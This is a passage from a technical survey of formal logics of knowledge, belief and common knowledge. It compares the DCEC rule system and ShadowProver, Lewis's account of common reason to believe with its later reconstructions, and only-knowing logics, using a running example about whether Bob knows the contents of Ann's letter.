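This conclusion doesn't require common knowledge, because the derivation uses it only to reach lines 3 and 4, which are about Ann alone. She could know ¬s by R1, from seeing where Bob is standing, and the implication from experience with letters. The common-knowledge premises matter when we ask what Bob believes about Ann's belief. However, none of the rules in the table yields C(t,¬s), so we would have to add it as a premise.

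### Times, and beliefs that never go away

Every step in the two derivations takes place at time t, but the rules also allow later times. R3 requires only that no agent's knowledge be dated earlier than the common knowledge. If p is common knowledge at noon, then Ann knows at noon that Bob will know p in the evening. The rule therefore assumes that nobody forgets and that everybody can rely on this.

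The sentences themselves also need to include times. If s meant just "Bob has seen the letter", Ann would know ¬s by R3 at every later time, even after Bob had read the letter. With the date included, what she knows stays true. Likewise, in the evening she still believes that Bob did not know p at noon, which is compatible with his having learnt it since. Because R_K preserves knowledge over time, if Bob did not know p at noon, he did not know it at any earlier time either.

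Two rules that we haven't used so far are less careful. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 list, R5 reads

C(t, K(a,t₁,φ → ψ)) → (K(a,t₂,φ) → K(a,t₃,ψ)),

and R6 is the same with B in place of K. (The inner brackets are an addition. Perhaps C should cover the whole formula, but that makes no difference here.) Neither rule comes with any condition on the order of t₁, t₂ and t₃. Now let φ and ψ both be p. It is surely common knowledge that Bob knows p → p, so R5 takes us from his knowing p at one time to his knowing it at any other time, earlier or later. If he reads the letter in the evening, he already knew at noon what it said, which contradicts the conclusion that he didn't. Bob's evening reading would thus make a perfectly ordinary story inconsistent.

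This is probably an oversight, and easy to repair by requiring that t₃ be no earlier than t₁ or t₂. The repaired implications follow from R_K and R_B, which can carry both pieces of knowledge or belief forward to t₃ and combine them there. Peveler and colleagues' shorter list contains R_K, R_B and R1 to R4 under other labels, but omits R5 and R6. Still, the mistake illustrates the second drawback of working without models. Trying to prove soundness would have exposed it, since any sensible model of Bob's day is a counterexample to R5.

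R_B has a deeper problem because it explicitly carries beliefs forward. Every sentence is provable from itself, so whatever an agent believes at t₁, the agent also believes at every later time. Suppose a prankster convinces Bob in the morning that the letter is about the lecture, and Bob reads it himself in the evening. He now believes p by R1 and R2, but he also still believes ¬p by R_B. Since everything is provable from a contradiction, applying R_B again makes him believe every sentence. If Ann knows about both events, she has to conclude that Bob believes everything. The same happens under R12 if a speaker asserts something and later takes it back, because the listener will conclude that the speaker now believes both the assertion and its negation.

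One could restrict R_B to the case t₁ = t₂, so that agents draw conclusions from their present beliefs, and add a separate rule for memory that new evidence can override. The derivations above would not change. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, address a related problem, in which an agent must settle an ethical question from reports that may be inconsistent with one another. Such an agent needs a way to weigh the reports, which closure under proof doesn't provide.

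### Proofs by machine

Arkoudas and Bringsjord's 2004 paper already contains a rule-based logic of knowledge, though without times or a belief operator. It has the rule C φ → C K_a φ instead of an induction rule, and repeated use of this rule derives nested knowledge from common knowledge. They encoded the logic in Athena, an interactive proof system for first-order logic. Formulas such as K_a p become objects that first-order sentences can describe, and each inference rule becomes an axiom about which formulas follow from which. Ordinary first-order theorem provers can then search for proofs about the logic's own proofs. They proved the cut rule, for example, in about ten seconds.

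Arkoudas and Bringsjord's test case was the wise men puzzle, in which people work out what is on their own foreheads after others admit they do not know. The core of the solution is the lemma that if an agent does not know φ but knows that ¬ψ implies φ, and would know ¬ψ if it were true, then ψ is true. Because Athena's variables can range over formulas and agents, they could prove this once and apply it to a list of wise men in a single step, whereas the work in a direct proof grows with the square of the list's length. Their program solves the puzzle for any number of men.

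For n + 1 wise men, the program needs 2n + 1 premises. Of these, n each state that it is common knowledge that a particular man does not know whether he has a mark. As with the letter, this ignorance must be supplied as a premise because the program does not derive it. Arkoudas and Bringsjord point out that such a premise assumes, among other things, that the men are truthful, that they know each other to be truthful, and that everybody hears and believes each announcement.

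The puzzle is still a favourite test for both traditions. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) models it with possible worlds in a proof assistant, and the same set-up settles variants, such as one with a false announcement, by a proof or a countermodel. In the other tradition, *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) represents how information passes from one man to the next without using states or worlds, but it does not formalise everything that goes into the men's reasoning. For our question the possible-worlds treatment has a clear advantage, since a countermodel shows that a premise is missing, while a failed search for a proof may only mean that we have not searched long enough.

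#### ShadowProver

DCEC has quantifiers, so no program can decide in every case whether a sentence is provable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a theorem prover called ShadowProver, which they designed to avoid the faults of two older methods. The first treats "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate. This is fast but leads to contradictions, because first-order logic lets us swap names for the same thing even in statements about what someone knows. The second encodes the entire proof theory in first-order logic, as in Athena. This is accurate but, they say, can be "excruciatingly slow".

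ShadowProver alternates between ordinary first-order proof search and the rules for the mental operators. Before each call to the first-order prover, it replaces every formula that begins with a mental operator by a single unanalysed letter, its "shadow". The first-order prover then can't tamper with what is inside. On the letter example, a run could go like this:

1. The premises C(t,¬s) and C(t, ¬s → ¬K(b,t,p)) become two letters, from which the first-order prover can derive nothing about Ann.
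2. ShadowProver applies R3 to the original premises and obtains K(a,t,¬s) and K(a,t, ¬s → ¬K(b,t,p)).
3. To apply R_K, it asks the first-order prover what follows from the content of Ann's knowledge. With q as the shadow of K(b,t,p), that content is ¬s and ¬s → ¬q, and the answer is ¬q.
4. It restores K(b,t,p) in place of q and records K(a,t,¬K(b,t,p)). R2 then leads to Ann's belief, as before.

Peveler and colleagues used the prover in a meeting room meant to detect when participants acted on outdated information. The room had microphones and screens, and its planner accepts nested beliefs as goals, such as Jack believing that Jill believes there is one block on the table. Among other things, they require some property of the room to be common knowledge among the people in it, though they concede that this may not be strictly achievable.

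#### False beliefs at every level

In the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for children, Cara puts an object into a box while Dan watches. Dan leaves, Cara moves the object to another box, and Dan returns. To predict correctly where Dan will look, one has to attribute to him a belief one knows to be false. Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008) formalised the task and simulated the reasoning in *Toward formalizing common-sense psychology*. According to a comparison by Bolander (2016), their system controlled an avatar in the virtual world Second Life and handled only beliefs about one other person's beliefs about the world, while an earlier Prolog program could handle one more level of nested beliefs.

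Rules like those of DCEC account naturally for Dan's mistake. He saw the object go into the first box, so he knows that it was there. By the event calculus's principle of inertia, things stay as they are unless an event changes them. Dan's Γ includes no event that moved the object, so by R_B he believes that it is still in the first box. The simulation can stop before Dan opens the box. If it continued, he would find the box empty and should then drop his old belief about where the object is, but under R_B he would keep it.

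Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, extended the simulation to any number of levels. At level two, Dan secretly watches Cara move the object, so he believes that she believes that he believes it is in the first box. At level three, Cara secretly watches him watching, and the formula that characterises the task is

B_Cara B_Dan B_Cara B_Dan (the object is in the first box).

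Each further hidden observer adds another operator. Since these chains resemble the ones that common knowledge generates, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could use ShadowProver's treatment of C to handle them, and a computable version of a rule with infinitely many premises covers all levels at once. Their paper is only two pages long and includes no proofs or running times. (Its list of what holds after the switch also has Cara believing that the object is in the first box, presumably a slip for Dan, since she has just moved it.)

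Bolander wants a formalisation of such a story to consist only of formalised actions, which is stricter than requiring only premises from which the right answer follows. For the letter, we would start from "Ann opens the envelope in front of Bob" and use the logic to derive what each of them knows. The derivation in DCEC does not meet this standard, because we had to write the premise about Bob's ignorance ourselves.

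### Belief contexts

The idea of replacing possible worlds with rules for moving in and out of an agent's beliefs predates DCEC. Fausto Giunchiglia and Luciano Serafini developed it in the early 1990s, and Serafini and Alessandro Cimatti applied it to the wise men. They represent each point of view by a context, a small theory with its own language and facts. There is a context for the outside observer, one for Ann's beliefs as the observer sees them, one for Bob's beliefs as Ann sees them, and so on.

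Ordinary inference takes place within a context, and bridge rules connect one context to another. If the observer's context contains "Ann believes φ", we may write φ in Ann's context. Conversely, if we derive φ in Ann's context, we may write "Ann believes φ" in the observer's, provided that φ does not depend on an assumption we made only inside Ann's context. Without this condition, we could assume anything in Ann's context and conclude that she believes it. Restricting necessitation to theorems prevents the same mistake.

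Further bridge rules copy common beliefs into everyone's context. This gives a short derivation for the letter, with belief in place of knowledge throughout:

1. The observer's context contains the common beliefs ¬s and ¬s → ¬B_b p.
2. The bridge rules copy both into Ann's context.
3. Inside Ann's context, modus ponens gives ¬B_b p.
4. Moving back up, the observer concludes B_a ¬B_b p.

The negation again comes from the second premise, which is less plausible for belief than for knowledge, because Bob may have a hunch about a letter he hasn't seen.

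R_B combines steps 2 to 4 into one, since its condition Γ ⊢ φ covers the whole argument inside Ann's context. DCEC can also express times, perception and the difference between knowledge and belief, but contexts allow more flexibility in modelling how agents reason. Giunchiglia and Serafini proved that, with the full set of bridge rules and the same logic in every context, their systems have the same theorems as standard modal logics, and so also make agents omniscient. But different contexts can use different logics. If we gave Ann's context both facts about Bob but left out modus ponens, she would believe both facts without concluding that he does not believe p.

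## Common knowledge as shared reasons to believe

So far we have assumed that Bob's position is common knowledge. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis started instead with the situation that makes something common knowledge, such as a room in which Ann and Bob are in full view of each other. On his account, such a situation gives each of them reason to believe certain things, including some about what the other has reason to believe. In *Reasoning with reasons*, Vromen (2023) describes having reason to believe as a normative relation between a person and a proposition, not a mental state. Ann can have reason to believe something she has never thought about, so an endless series of nested reasons takes up none of her memory or time.

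### Three conditions and a theorem

Lewis's basic relation is indication. A state of affairs A indicates φ to Ann if having reason to believe that A holds would thereby give her reason to believe φ. Cranefield (2024), in *Engineering Social Order in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives two examples from the literature. Your saying that you will come back tomorrow to continue our meeting indicates that you will, and a flash of lightning indicates that thunder will follow within seconds. Neither inference is logically valid, so indication also covers inductive reasoning. What A indicates to people depends on their inductive standards and background information.

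The word "thereby" is essential because, without it, A would indicate to Ann everything she had reason to believe on any ground. For example, seeing Bob across the room would indicate to her that Paris is in France.

Let R_i φ mean that i has reason to believe φ, and let Ind_i(A, φ) mean that A indicates φ to i, where i, j and k can each be Ann or Bob. If A actually holds, it is a basis for common knowledge of φ under three conditions, for every choice of i and j:

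- C1: R_i A. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
- C2: Ind_i(A, R_j A). A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
- C3: Ind_i(A, φ). A indicates φ to everyone.

(These labels are unrelated to the operator C.) In the letter example, let A be the scene in the room, with Ann reading in plain view and Bob sitting opposite her, behind the page. Let φ be ¬s, "Bob has not seen the letter". Both can see the scene, and each can see that the other is well placed to see it. The page faces away from Bob, so the scene also indicates ¬s to both.

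According to Lewis's theorem, if A is a basis for φ, then R_i R_j … R_k φ holds for every string, however long. The series consists of reasons to believe, not knowledge or actual beliefs, and φ may be false, as it may be in common belief. In 1978 Lewis called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing guarantees that φ is known "or even that it will be true". Some later authors prefer "common reason to believe".

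### The gap in the proof

To get from indications to reasons, Lewis uses a principle that follows directly from his definition:

A1: If Ind_i(A, φ) and R_i A, then R_i φ.

The first three levels of his proof are:

1. Ind_i(A, φ) (C3)
2. R_i φ (C1, line 1, A1)
3. Ind_i(A, R_j φ) (C2, line 1, S)
4. R_i R_j φ (C1, line 3, A1)
5. Ind_i(A, R_j R_k φ) (C2, line 3, S)
6. R_i R_j R_k φ (C1, line 5, A1)

Lines 3 and 5 rely on a further principle:

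S: If Ind_i(A, R_j A) and Ind_i(A, φ), then Ind_i(A, R_j φ).

In other words, if A indicates φ to me, and also indicates to me that you have reason to believe A, then A indicates to me that you have reason to believe φ. This doesn't follow from the definition of indication. Suppose that invitations come in blue envelopes, and that Ann has learnt this but has no reason to think that Bob has. When she picks up a blue envelope in front of him, this indicates to her that she has an invitation and that Bob has reason to believe the envelope is blue, but not that he has reason to believe she has an invitation.

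Lewis knew he needed more than the three conditions, and appealed to "suitable ancillary premises regarding our rationality, inductive standards, and background information". Each person must have reason to believe that the others share enough of these for A to indicate the same things to everyone. But Lewis did not derive S from this assumption, and Namachivayam finds him "rather opaque" about what the premises are in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026). One formal version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, simply defines people as "symmetric reasoners" with respect to A if they satisfy a counterpart of S.

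### Cubitt and Sugden's two axioms

Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proposed a better-motivated solution in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). On their reading, Ann has reason to believe φ if φ is true in a logic of reasoning that she endorses, which means that she either treats φ as self-evident or can derive it from things she treats as self-evident. A indicates φ to her if her logic has a rule that allows her to infer φ from "A holds". In place of S they use two axioms, which Vromen states as follows:

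- C4: If Ind_i(A, ψ), then R_i Ind_j(A, ψ).
- A6: If Ind_i(A, R_j A) and R_i Ind_j(A, ψ), then Ind_i(A, R_j ψ).

By C4, Ann has reason to believe that A indicates to Bob whatever it indicates to her. A6 is a matter of logic. Suppose Ann has reason to believe that Bob's rules take him from A to ψ. Then she has reason to believe that if he has reason to believe A, he has reason to believe ψ. If her own rules allow her to infer the "if" part from A, they also allow her to infer the "then" part. Line 3 of Lewis's proof now becomes two lines:

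- 3a. R_i Ind_j(A, φ) (line 1, C4)
- 3b. Ind_i(A, R_j φ) (C2, line 3a, A6)

Line 5 and the corresponding line at every later level split in the same way, as the full proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* shows.

The advantage over S is that C4 isolates the assumption about people. In the blue envelope case, A6 is still true but C4 fails. C4 can't hold for every ψ in a group whose members have private information, but the proof needs it only for φ and for the nested reasons to believe φ.

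In *Common reasoning in games*, Cubitt and Sugden (2014) apply the same approach to players who reason about one another's rationality. They object that possible-worlds reconstructions of Lewis tend to lose much of what was original in his work. Such models specify what each player knows, but not the reasoning steps that could have led the player to that knowledge.

Vromen has two objections to Cubitt and Sugden's own account. The first is that it requires each person's logic to be consistent, so nobody can have reason to believe both φ and ¬φ, even though conflicting reasons are common. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to believe that he was not. Ann would be in a similar position if she could see Bob across the room but had also heard that the sender of the letter likes to talk. The second objection is that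 the account gives everyone reason to believe every tautology. Lewis expects people to believe what they have reason to believe if this isn't too hard, so they would believe every tautology that isn't too hard to work out. This seems minor compared with the logical omniscience of the earlier systems.

### Sillari's possible worlds

In *A logical framework for convention* (2005), Sillari tries to show that we can represent Lewis's distinctions without giving up possible worlds. R_i becomes an ordinary modal operator with its own accessibility relation, and the reachability test now defines common reason to believe. Sillari accepts that everyone then has reason to believe all tautologies, but adds that people won't come to believe them all.

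The difficulty lies in Sillari's definition of indication, by which φ indicates ψ to i at a world if R_i φ and the ordinary conditional φ → ψ are both true there. Vromen uses a two-world model to show that this definition conflicts with A1, which Sillari also assumes. Our original model of the letter shows the same conflict. Ann has an invitation (p) at the actual world w but not at v. The scene A is the same at both worlds, and Bob can't tell them apart, so he has reason to believe A. Since p is true at w, so is A → p. By Sillari's definition, the scene therefore indicates to Bob that Ann has an invitation, and by A1 he has reason to believe it. But he has no such reason, because p is false at v.

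The definition fails because it requires A → p to be true but doesn't require Bob to have any reason to believe it. We could require R_b(A → p) instead, which would restore A1. But Lewis's theorem would then also need the assumption that each person has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe the conditional, which is C4 again. Vromen adds that Sillari's proof of the theorem doesn't work as it stands, because it applies the conditions on indication at worlds other than the actual one. If the conditions hold only at the actual world, that step is unjustified, and if they hold at every world, the theorem is trivial.

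### Reasons as objects

Lewis wrote that A indicates to me that you have reason to believe φ, "this reason being" your reason to believe that A holds. Vromen concludes that reasons are things that we can identify and combine, and that an operator such as R_i hides this. Vromen's own logic borrows from justification logic. The formula r :_i φ means that r is a reason for i to believe φ, and R_i φ now means that there is at least one such reason. Reasons combine by an application rule:

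AR: From s :_i (φ → ψ) and r :_i φ, infer s·r :_i ψ.

Ind_i(A, φ) is short for R_i(A → φ), so indication no longer needs its own definition. If s is Ann's reason to believe A → φ and r is her reason to believe A, then s·r is her reason to believe φ. Vromen accounts for "thereby" by the fact that s·r contains r.

A1 and A6 become theorems, and C4 turns into R_i(A → ψ) → R_i R_j(A → ψ). The proof up to the second level is:

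1. R_i(A → φ) (C3)
2. R_i R_j(A → φ) (line 1, C4)
3. R_i(R_j A → R_j φ) (line 2)
4. R_i(A → R_j A) (C2)
5. R_i(A → R_j φ) (lines 3 and 4)
6. R_i R_j φ (C1, line 5, AR)

Line 5 has the same form as line 1, so the argument can start again from there, and Vromen gives a proper proof by induction for all levels. Lines 3 and 5 require everyone to have reasons to believe three simple principles. The first lets us join two sentences with "and", and the second lets us chain two conditionals. The third is that others who have reason to believe a conditional and its "if" part also have reason to believe its "then" part. The argument doesn't require reasons to believe any other tautologies.

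This is the most economical of the three proofs, and it shows that C4 is the one assumption about other people that logic can't supply. But Vromen's notion of indication still seems too weak. Ann has read the letter and has a reason r to believe p. The first of the three principles is φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)), and she has some reason t to believe the instance p → (A → (p ∧ A)). By the application rule, t·r is a reason to believe A → (p ∧ A). So the scene in the room indicates to her that she has an invitation and that the scene holds, although the scene has no bearing on the letter's contents. Vromen rejected the reading without "thereby" because it made indication trivial in much the same way. The theorem still holds, because Vromen also restricts C4 to φ and the nested reasons to believe φ. Without the restriction, Ann's private information would give her reason to believe that Bob has it too.

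The same principle leads to a problem when reasons conflict. If someone has one reason to believe that Nixon was a pacifist and another to believe that he wasn't, then by two applications of the rule they also have a reason to believe that he both was and wasn't.

Namachivayam tries to rely on Lewis's ancillary premises as little as possible by putting the levels into the conditions themselves. A must indicate φ to everyone, must also indicate to everyone that C1 and this condition hold, and so on without end. The steps between levels then need no justification, and a rule much like the induction rule for C can establish the whole list at once. Namachivayam also makes "reason to believe" more demanding. To have inductive reason to believe A, people must be able to settle in the long run whether A holds, starting from a "yes" that rests on true evidence, with as few changes of mind as possible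 and no more than they are willing to make. A indicates φ only if A and that evidence together entail φ. If these conditions are met and A is true, φ is true too, so this account is closer to knowledge than Lewis's. Namachivayam further argues that Lewis requires too much by demanding a single basis for the whole series, since Ann and Bob could have different true reasons at each level.

### From reasons to actual beliefs

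People act on their beliefs, so Lewis also has to say when someone with a reason to believe φ will believe φ. He says that anyone with "a sufficient degree of rationality" will. He did not expect people to form beliefs at every level, however. The nested reasons are "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", but forming a belief takes actual reasoning, so people will form beliefs at only the first few levels.

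If Ann has reason to believe that Bob has not seen the letter, she only needs to be rational enough herself to believe it. R_a R_b ¬s gives her reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe he has not seen it. To believe that he *does* believe it, she must also have reason to believe that he is rational enough to believe what he has reason to believe. Each further level requires another assumption of this kind.

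Lewis's phrase doesn't specify when these assumptions are true. As Vromen explains, "rationality" here means only that people come to believe what they have reason to believe, and higher-level beliefs require more of it. If Ann failed to form a third-level belief, we would have to say that she was not rational enough, and we have no independent way to check.

Cubitt and Sugden examined the extreme case of faultless reasoners, who believe everything they have reason to believe. Suppose that A is a basis for common knowledge that everyone reasons faultlessly, as well as for φ. Two more axioms let people put together what A indicates to them:

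- A3: If Ind_i(A, φ) and Ind_i(A, ψ), then Ind_i(A, φ ∧ ψ).
- A5: If Ind_i(A, φ), and φ entails ψ, then Ind_i(A, ψ).

A indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe φ and that he reasons faultlessly. By A3 and A5, it also indicates to her that he believes φ. So she has reason to believe that he believes φ, and since she also reasons faultlessly, she believes it. Repeating this reasoning gives common belief in φ. Cubitt and Sugden concede that no real group meets these conditions.

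To model imperfect reasoners, Sillari gives each person an awareness set, a list of the sentences that the person can consider. Ann believes φ if she has reason to believe φ and φ is on her list. This makes it easy to describe someone who stops at the second level, but it doesn't explain why they stop, because the modeler chooses which sentences are on the list.

Vromen suggests tentatively that higher levels are harder because the reasons themselves become more complex. Ann's reason to believe ¬s has two parts, her reason r to believe A and her reason to believe A → ¬s. If we write out her reason to believe R_b ¬s from the proof above, it has six:

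(t₂·((t₁·d)·(t₃·u)))·r

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are her reasons to believe the three logical principles, d is her reason to believe that A implies R_b A, and u is the reason that C4 provides. This formula is clearly more complex than the one at the first level. The formula at the third level is the same except that a new reason replaces u. C4 establishes only that this new reason exists, so the formula doesn't show any further complexity it may have.

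Conflicting reasons make the step to belief harder still. If Ann has one reason to believe that Bob knows what the letter says and another to believe that he doesn't, then by Lewis's rule she would believe both if she were sufficiently rational. To avoid this, "reason to believe" in the rule has to mean something like "more reason to believe than not", and the proof would then have to show that reasons of this stronger kind pass from one level to the next. Even these stronger reasons need not amount to certainty. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, stress that one can have reason to believe φ without being able to rule out ¬φ, and use this to explain how the rough height of a sailboat's mast can be public between two people who lack common knowledge of it.

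### "Any fool" and the monument in the Agora

Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt (2024), in *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*, turned Lewis's conditions into a program that lets a software agent work out what is common knowledge. The agent records what it perceives and believes. This record includes a model of what "any fool" perceives and believes. The phrase is John McCarthy's, and here it means an arbitrary member of the group. Any fool's model contains a model of any other fool, and so on. Theory-of-mind rules add new entries to these models. There is always some reason for the beliefs the program creates, so Cranefield and colleagues can treat "believes" and "has reason to believe" as the same.

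A state of affairs is now a set of percepts, and A indicates φ if the rules yield a proof tree that leads from A to φ. Lewis's conditions become checks on the models:

- C1: If the agent perceives A, then any fool perceives A.
- C2: That any fool perceives A indicates that, in any fool's model, any other fool perceives A.
- C3: That any fool perceives A indicates that any fool believes φ.

Their test case comes from a treason trial in classical Athens. The prosecutor argued that the fate of traitors was common knowledge because a monument in the Agora, the public square, recorded it. In the program, the inscription names Hipparchus as a traitor. Cranefield lists seven theory-of-mind rules for the case. Under these rules, citizens in the Agora perceive that they are there, agree on what can be seen from there, and believe what they perceive and what is written on public monuments. Any fool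 in the Agora therefore perceives the inscription and believes that Hipparchus was a traitor.

C4 requires that if any fool's perceiving A indicates a belief in φ at some depth of nesting, then the same holds with everything moved one level down. This is harder to check because there are infinitely many depths and the program can build only finitely many models. Cranefield and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the agent's model of any fool with the model of any other fool inside it. If the two contain the same percepts, beliefs and rules apart from the names, C4 follows. This is because a derivation in the first model uses only what that model contains, so the agent can repeat it in the second and reach the same conclusion one level deeper. C2 connects the two models, and by induction any fool believes that any fool believes, to any depth, that φ.

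The result lets a program verify Lewis's infinite series in finite time, but both models belong to the same agent. They match largely because the seventh rule, which is Lewis's premise about shared standards written as an instruction, copies the agent's rules into its model of every other citizen. The program would therefore still classify the inscription as common knowledge if half the citizens in the Agora couldn't read.

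### What Bob's ignorance requires

The scene in the room is a basis for ¬s, so Lewis's theorem gives us R_a R_b ¬s, R_b R_a R_b ¬s and so on. None of these formulas is about what Bob does not know. The theorem only places R's in front of φ, so to obtain a reason to believe ¬K_b p we have to put ¬K_b p in the place of φ, and C3 then requires the scene to indicate it. For Ann, the derivation is:

1. Ind_a(A, ¬s) (the page faces away from Bob)
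2. Ind_a(A, ¬s → ¬K_b p) (further premise)
3. Ind_a(A, ¬K_b p) (lines 1 and 2, A3, A5)
4. R_a ¬K_b p (C1, line 3, A1)
5. B_a ¬K_b p (line 4, provided Ann is sufficiently rational)

Line 2 plays the same role as the second public premise in the earlier derivations. Nothing in the room shows whether the sender has already told Bob what is in the letter, so Ann has to rely on background information, for example that people seldom discuss their invitations with third parties. Lewis's account allows for this because what a scene indicates to people depends on what else they have reason to believe. The same scene can indicate to Ann that Bob doesn't know what the letter says if she thinks the sender is discreet, but not if she knows he is a gossip.

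The derivation uses only Ann's reasons, so it also works if Bob is secretly watching through the hidden camera and her belief that he doesn't know p is false. In that case, Bob has read the letter on his screen, so the scene doesn't indicate ¬K_b p to him, and ¬K_b p is not common knowledge even in Lewis's sense.

The program would also need a counterpart of line 2. Only Ann has read the letter, so her model of any fool does not include p. But the absence of p from that model is not a belief that any fool doesn't know p. To infer that belief, Ann would have to assume that the model includes everything from which Bob could have learnt p.

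## Deriving ignorance from all that an agent knows

In every derivation so far, we had to add the premise that Bob doesn't know p if he hasn't seen the letter. Hector Levesque, Joseph Halpern, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Vaishak Belle have developed logics in which Bob's ignorance can follow from a description of everything he knows.

A list of things that Bob knows is not enough to prove that he doesn't know p, because we can usually add K_b p to the list without contradiction, as we saw with the one-world model for the operator view. *Another Formalization of the Wise Man Puzzle* (McCarthy, 1975) describes this problem in McCarthy's earlier formalism, which could prove that the wise men eventually know the colour of their spots, but not that they don't know it when the king first asks.

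To derive what an agent doesn't know, we also have to state that the list of what it knows is complete. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* (Lakemeyer, 2013) gives an example. If all Bob knows is that George's father is a teacher, then Bob knows that someone is a teacher, but not who. If we say that Bob knows this but not that it is all he knows, we can't conclude that he doesn't know who is a teacher, because he might also know who George's father is.

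### Reasoning from missing information

*Circumscriptive Ignorance* (Konolige, 1982) introduced one way of stating completeness. It infers what an agent doesn't know by limiting, or "circumscribing", the information available to the agent. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) combines this with a model in which an agent has initial beliefs and a process for drawing conclusions from them. To show that Bob doesn't believe p, we list all his initial beliefs and check that the process can't reach p from them. The process need not draw every valid conclusion, so Bob can also be ignorant of something that follows from what he believes, such as the weekday of a date in the distant future. Konolige treats circumscription as only one kind of inference about ignorance. Another is when people conclude that they don't know something by reflecting on the limits of their own memory.

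A cruder method is the closed-world assumption, by which anything a system can't derive counts as false. Moore (1985) notes in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* that planning programs often relied on it. It works for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. It would be a bad rule for Bob, who can't derive p even though p is true. But Ann could sensibly apply it to K_b p, and assume that Bob doesn't know p if she can't derive that he does.

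Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic makes such reasoning precise for agents who reflect on their own beliefs. In his best-known example, Alice concludes that she has no brother, because she would know if she had one and she doesn't know of any. Let r mean that she has a brother, and B r that she believes it. Her premise is r → B r. Moore defines what she should believe, given a set A of premises, by means of stable expansions:

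Γ is a stable expansion of A if Γ contains exactly the logical consequences of the set consisting of the sentences in A, B φ for every φ in Γ, and ¬B φ for every φ not in Γ.

Alice cannot derive r from her premise, so r is not in Γ. Therefore ¬B r is in Γ, and with the premise it implies ¬r. If she later finds out that she has a brother, r becomes a premise and ¬r no longer follows. Reasoning in which extra premises can remove conclusions is called nonmonotonic.

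Γ appears on both sides of the definition, so a premise can have more than one stable expansion, or none. The premise B r → r has two, one with r and one without, since believing r would be enough to justify it. The premise ¬B r → r has none. If r were not in Γ, it would follow from the premise and so have to be in Γ, but if r were in Γ, nothing would justify it.

### Only-knowing for one agent

Levesque's logic of only-knowing, published in 1990, expresses completeness by an operator instead of a condition on sets of sentences. A world is now simply an assignment of true or false to every simple sentence, and W is the set of worlds that the agent considers possible. As Halpern and Lakemeyer (2001) explain in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, the logic has two basic operators and a third that combines them:

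- B φ is true if φ is true at every world in W.
- N φ is true if φ is true at every world outside W.
- O φ, "all the agent knows is φ", is short for B φ ∧ N ¬φ.

B φ requires every world in W to be a φ-world, and N ¬φ requires every φ-world to be in W. So O φ means that W is exactly the set of φ-worlds. If φ contains one of the operators, we keep W fixed while checking whether φ is true at a world. The source papers use "know" and "believe" interchangeably. We write B because W need not contain the actual world.

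With two simple sentences p and q, there are four worlds. If all Bob knows is q, his W consists of the two worlds where q is true. At one of these p is false, so he doesn't believe p. If we assumed only B q, W might contain just the world where both p and q are true, and then he would believe p. So O q → ¬B p is valid, while B q → ¬B p is not.

B and N each obey distribution, necessitation and both introspection principles. Ignorance comes from one further axiom:

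N φ → ¬B φ, if φ contains no operators and ¬φ is consistent.

If ¬φ is consistent, some world makes φ false. That world is either in W, in which case B φ is false, or outside W, in which case N φ is false. We call this the covering axiom because it depends on B and N together covering every world.

Levesque also proved that the possible belief sets of an agent who knows only φ are exactly the stable expansions of φ. The difficult premises give the same results as before, since two different sets W satisfy O(B r → r) and none satisfies O(¬B r → r).

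### Why several agents are harder

Once Ann has beliefs about Bob, each possibility she considers must include both a world and what Bob believes, which may include his beliefs about her. In an ordinary possible-worlds model, "every possibility that Ann rules out" would cover only the possibilities included in that model. The covering axiom has a similar problem, because applying it to sentences such as B_b p requires checking whether ¬φ is consistent in the logic that we are still defining.

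Two attempts from 1993 show that this is easy to get wrong. In Lakemeyer's system, it is impossible that all Ann knows is that p is not all Bob knows (¬O_b p), although Bob could tell her so. Halpern's *Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents* (1993) avoids that result, but it allows ¬O_b p to be true in every case Ann considers possible and every case she rules out, even though O_b p is consistent and should therefore be true in at least one of them.

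Halpern and Lakemeyer removed the circularity by adding an operator Sat, so that Sat φ means "φ is satisfiable". The covering axiom for Ann becomes

Sat ¬φ → (N_a φ → ¬B_a φ),

where φ may describe the world and other people's beliefs. This gave the right theorems, but required several axioms for Sat and a semantics built from sets of consistent sentences. Halpern and Lakemeyer themselves found the semantics less natural than they had hoped.

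Belle and Lakemeyer (2010), in *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited*, construct Ann's possibilities level by level instead:

- At level 1, an agent's epistemic state is a set of worlds.
- At level k, Ann's state is a set of pairs (w, e), where w is a world and e is a state for Bob at level k − 1.

In the letter example, suppose p is the only simple sentence. As before, p is true at w and false at v. Bob has four possible states at level 1: {w}, {v}, {w, v} and the empty set, in which he believes everything. Combining each state with each of the two worlds gives eight pairs. Ann's state at level 2 can be any set of these pairs, so she has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. She rules out the pairs that are not in her state, so what she rules out is now well defined, and N_a and O_a work as they did for one agent.

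The covering axiom also applies in stages, first to sentences without N, then to sentences built from those, and so on, so each consistency test uses only earlier stages. The system is complete for propositional logic and has the same valid sentences as Halpern and Lakemeyer's. *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke* (Aucher and Belle, 2015) gives a definition that works in ordinary possible-worlds models, using formulas that characterise a world up to a given depth of nesting.

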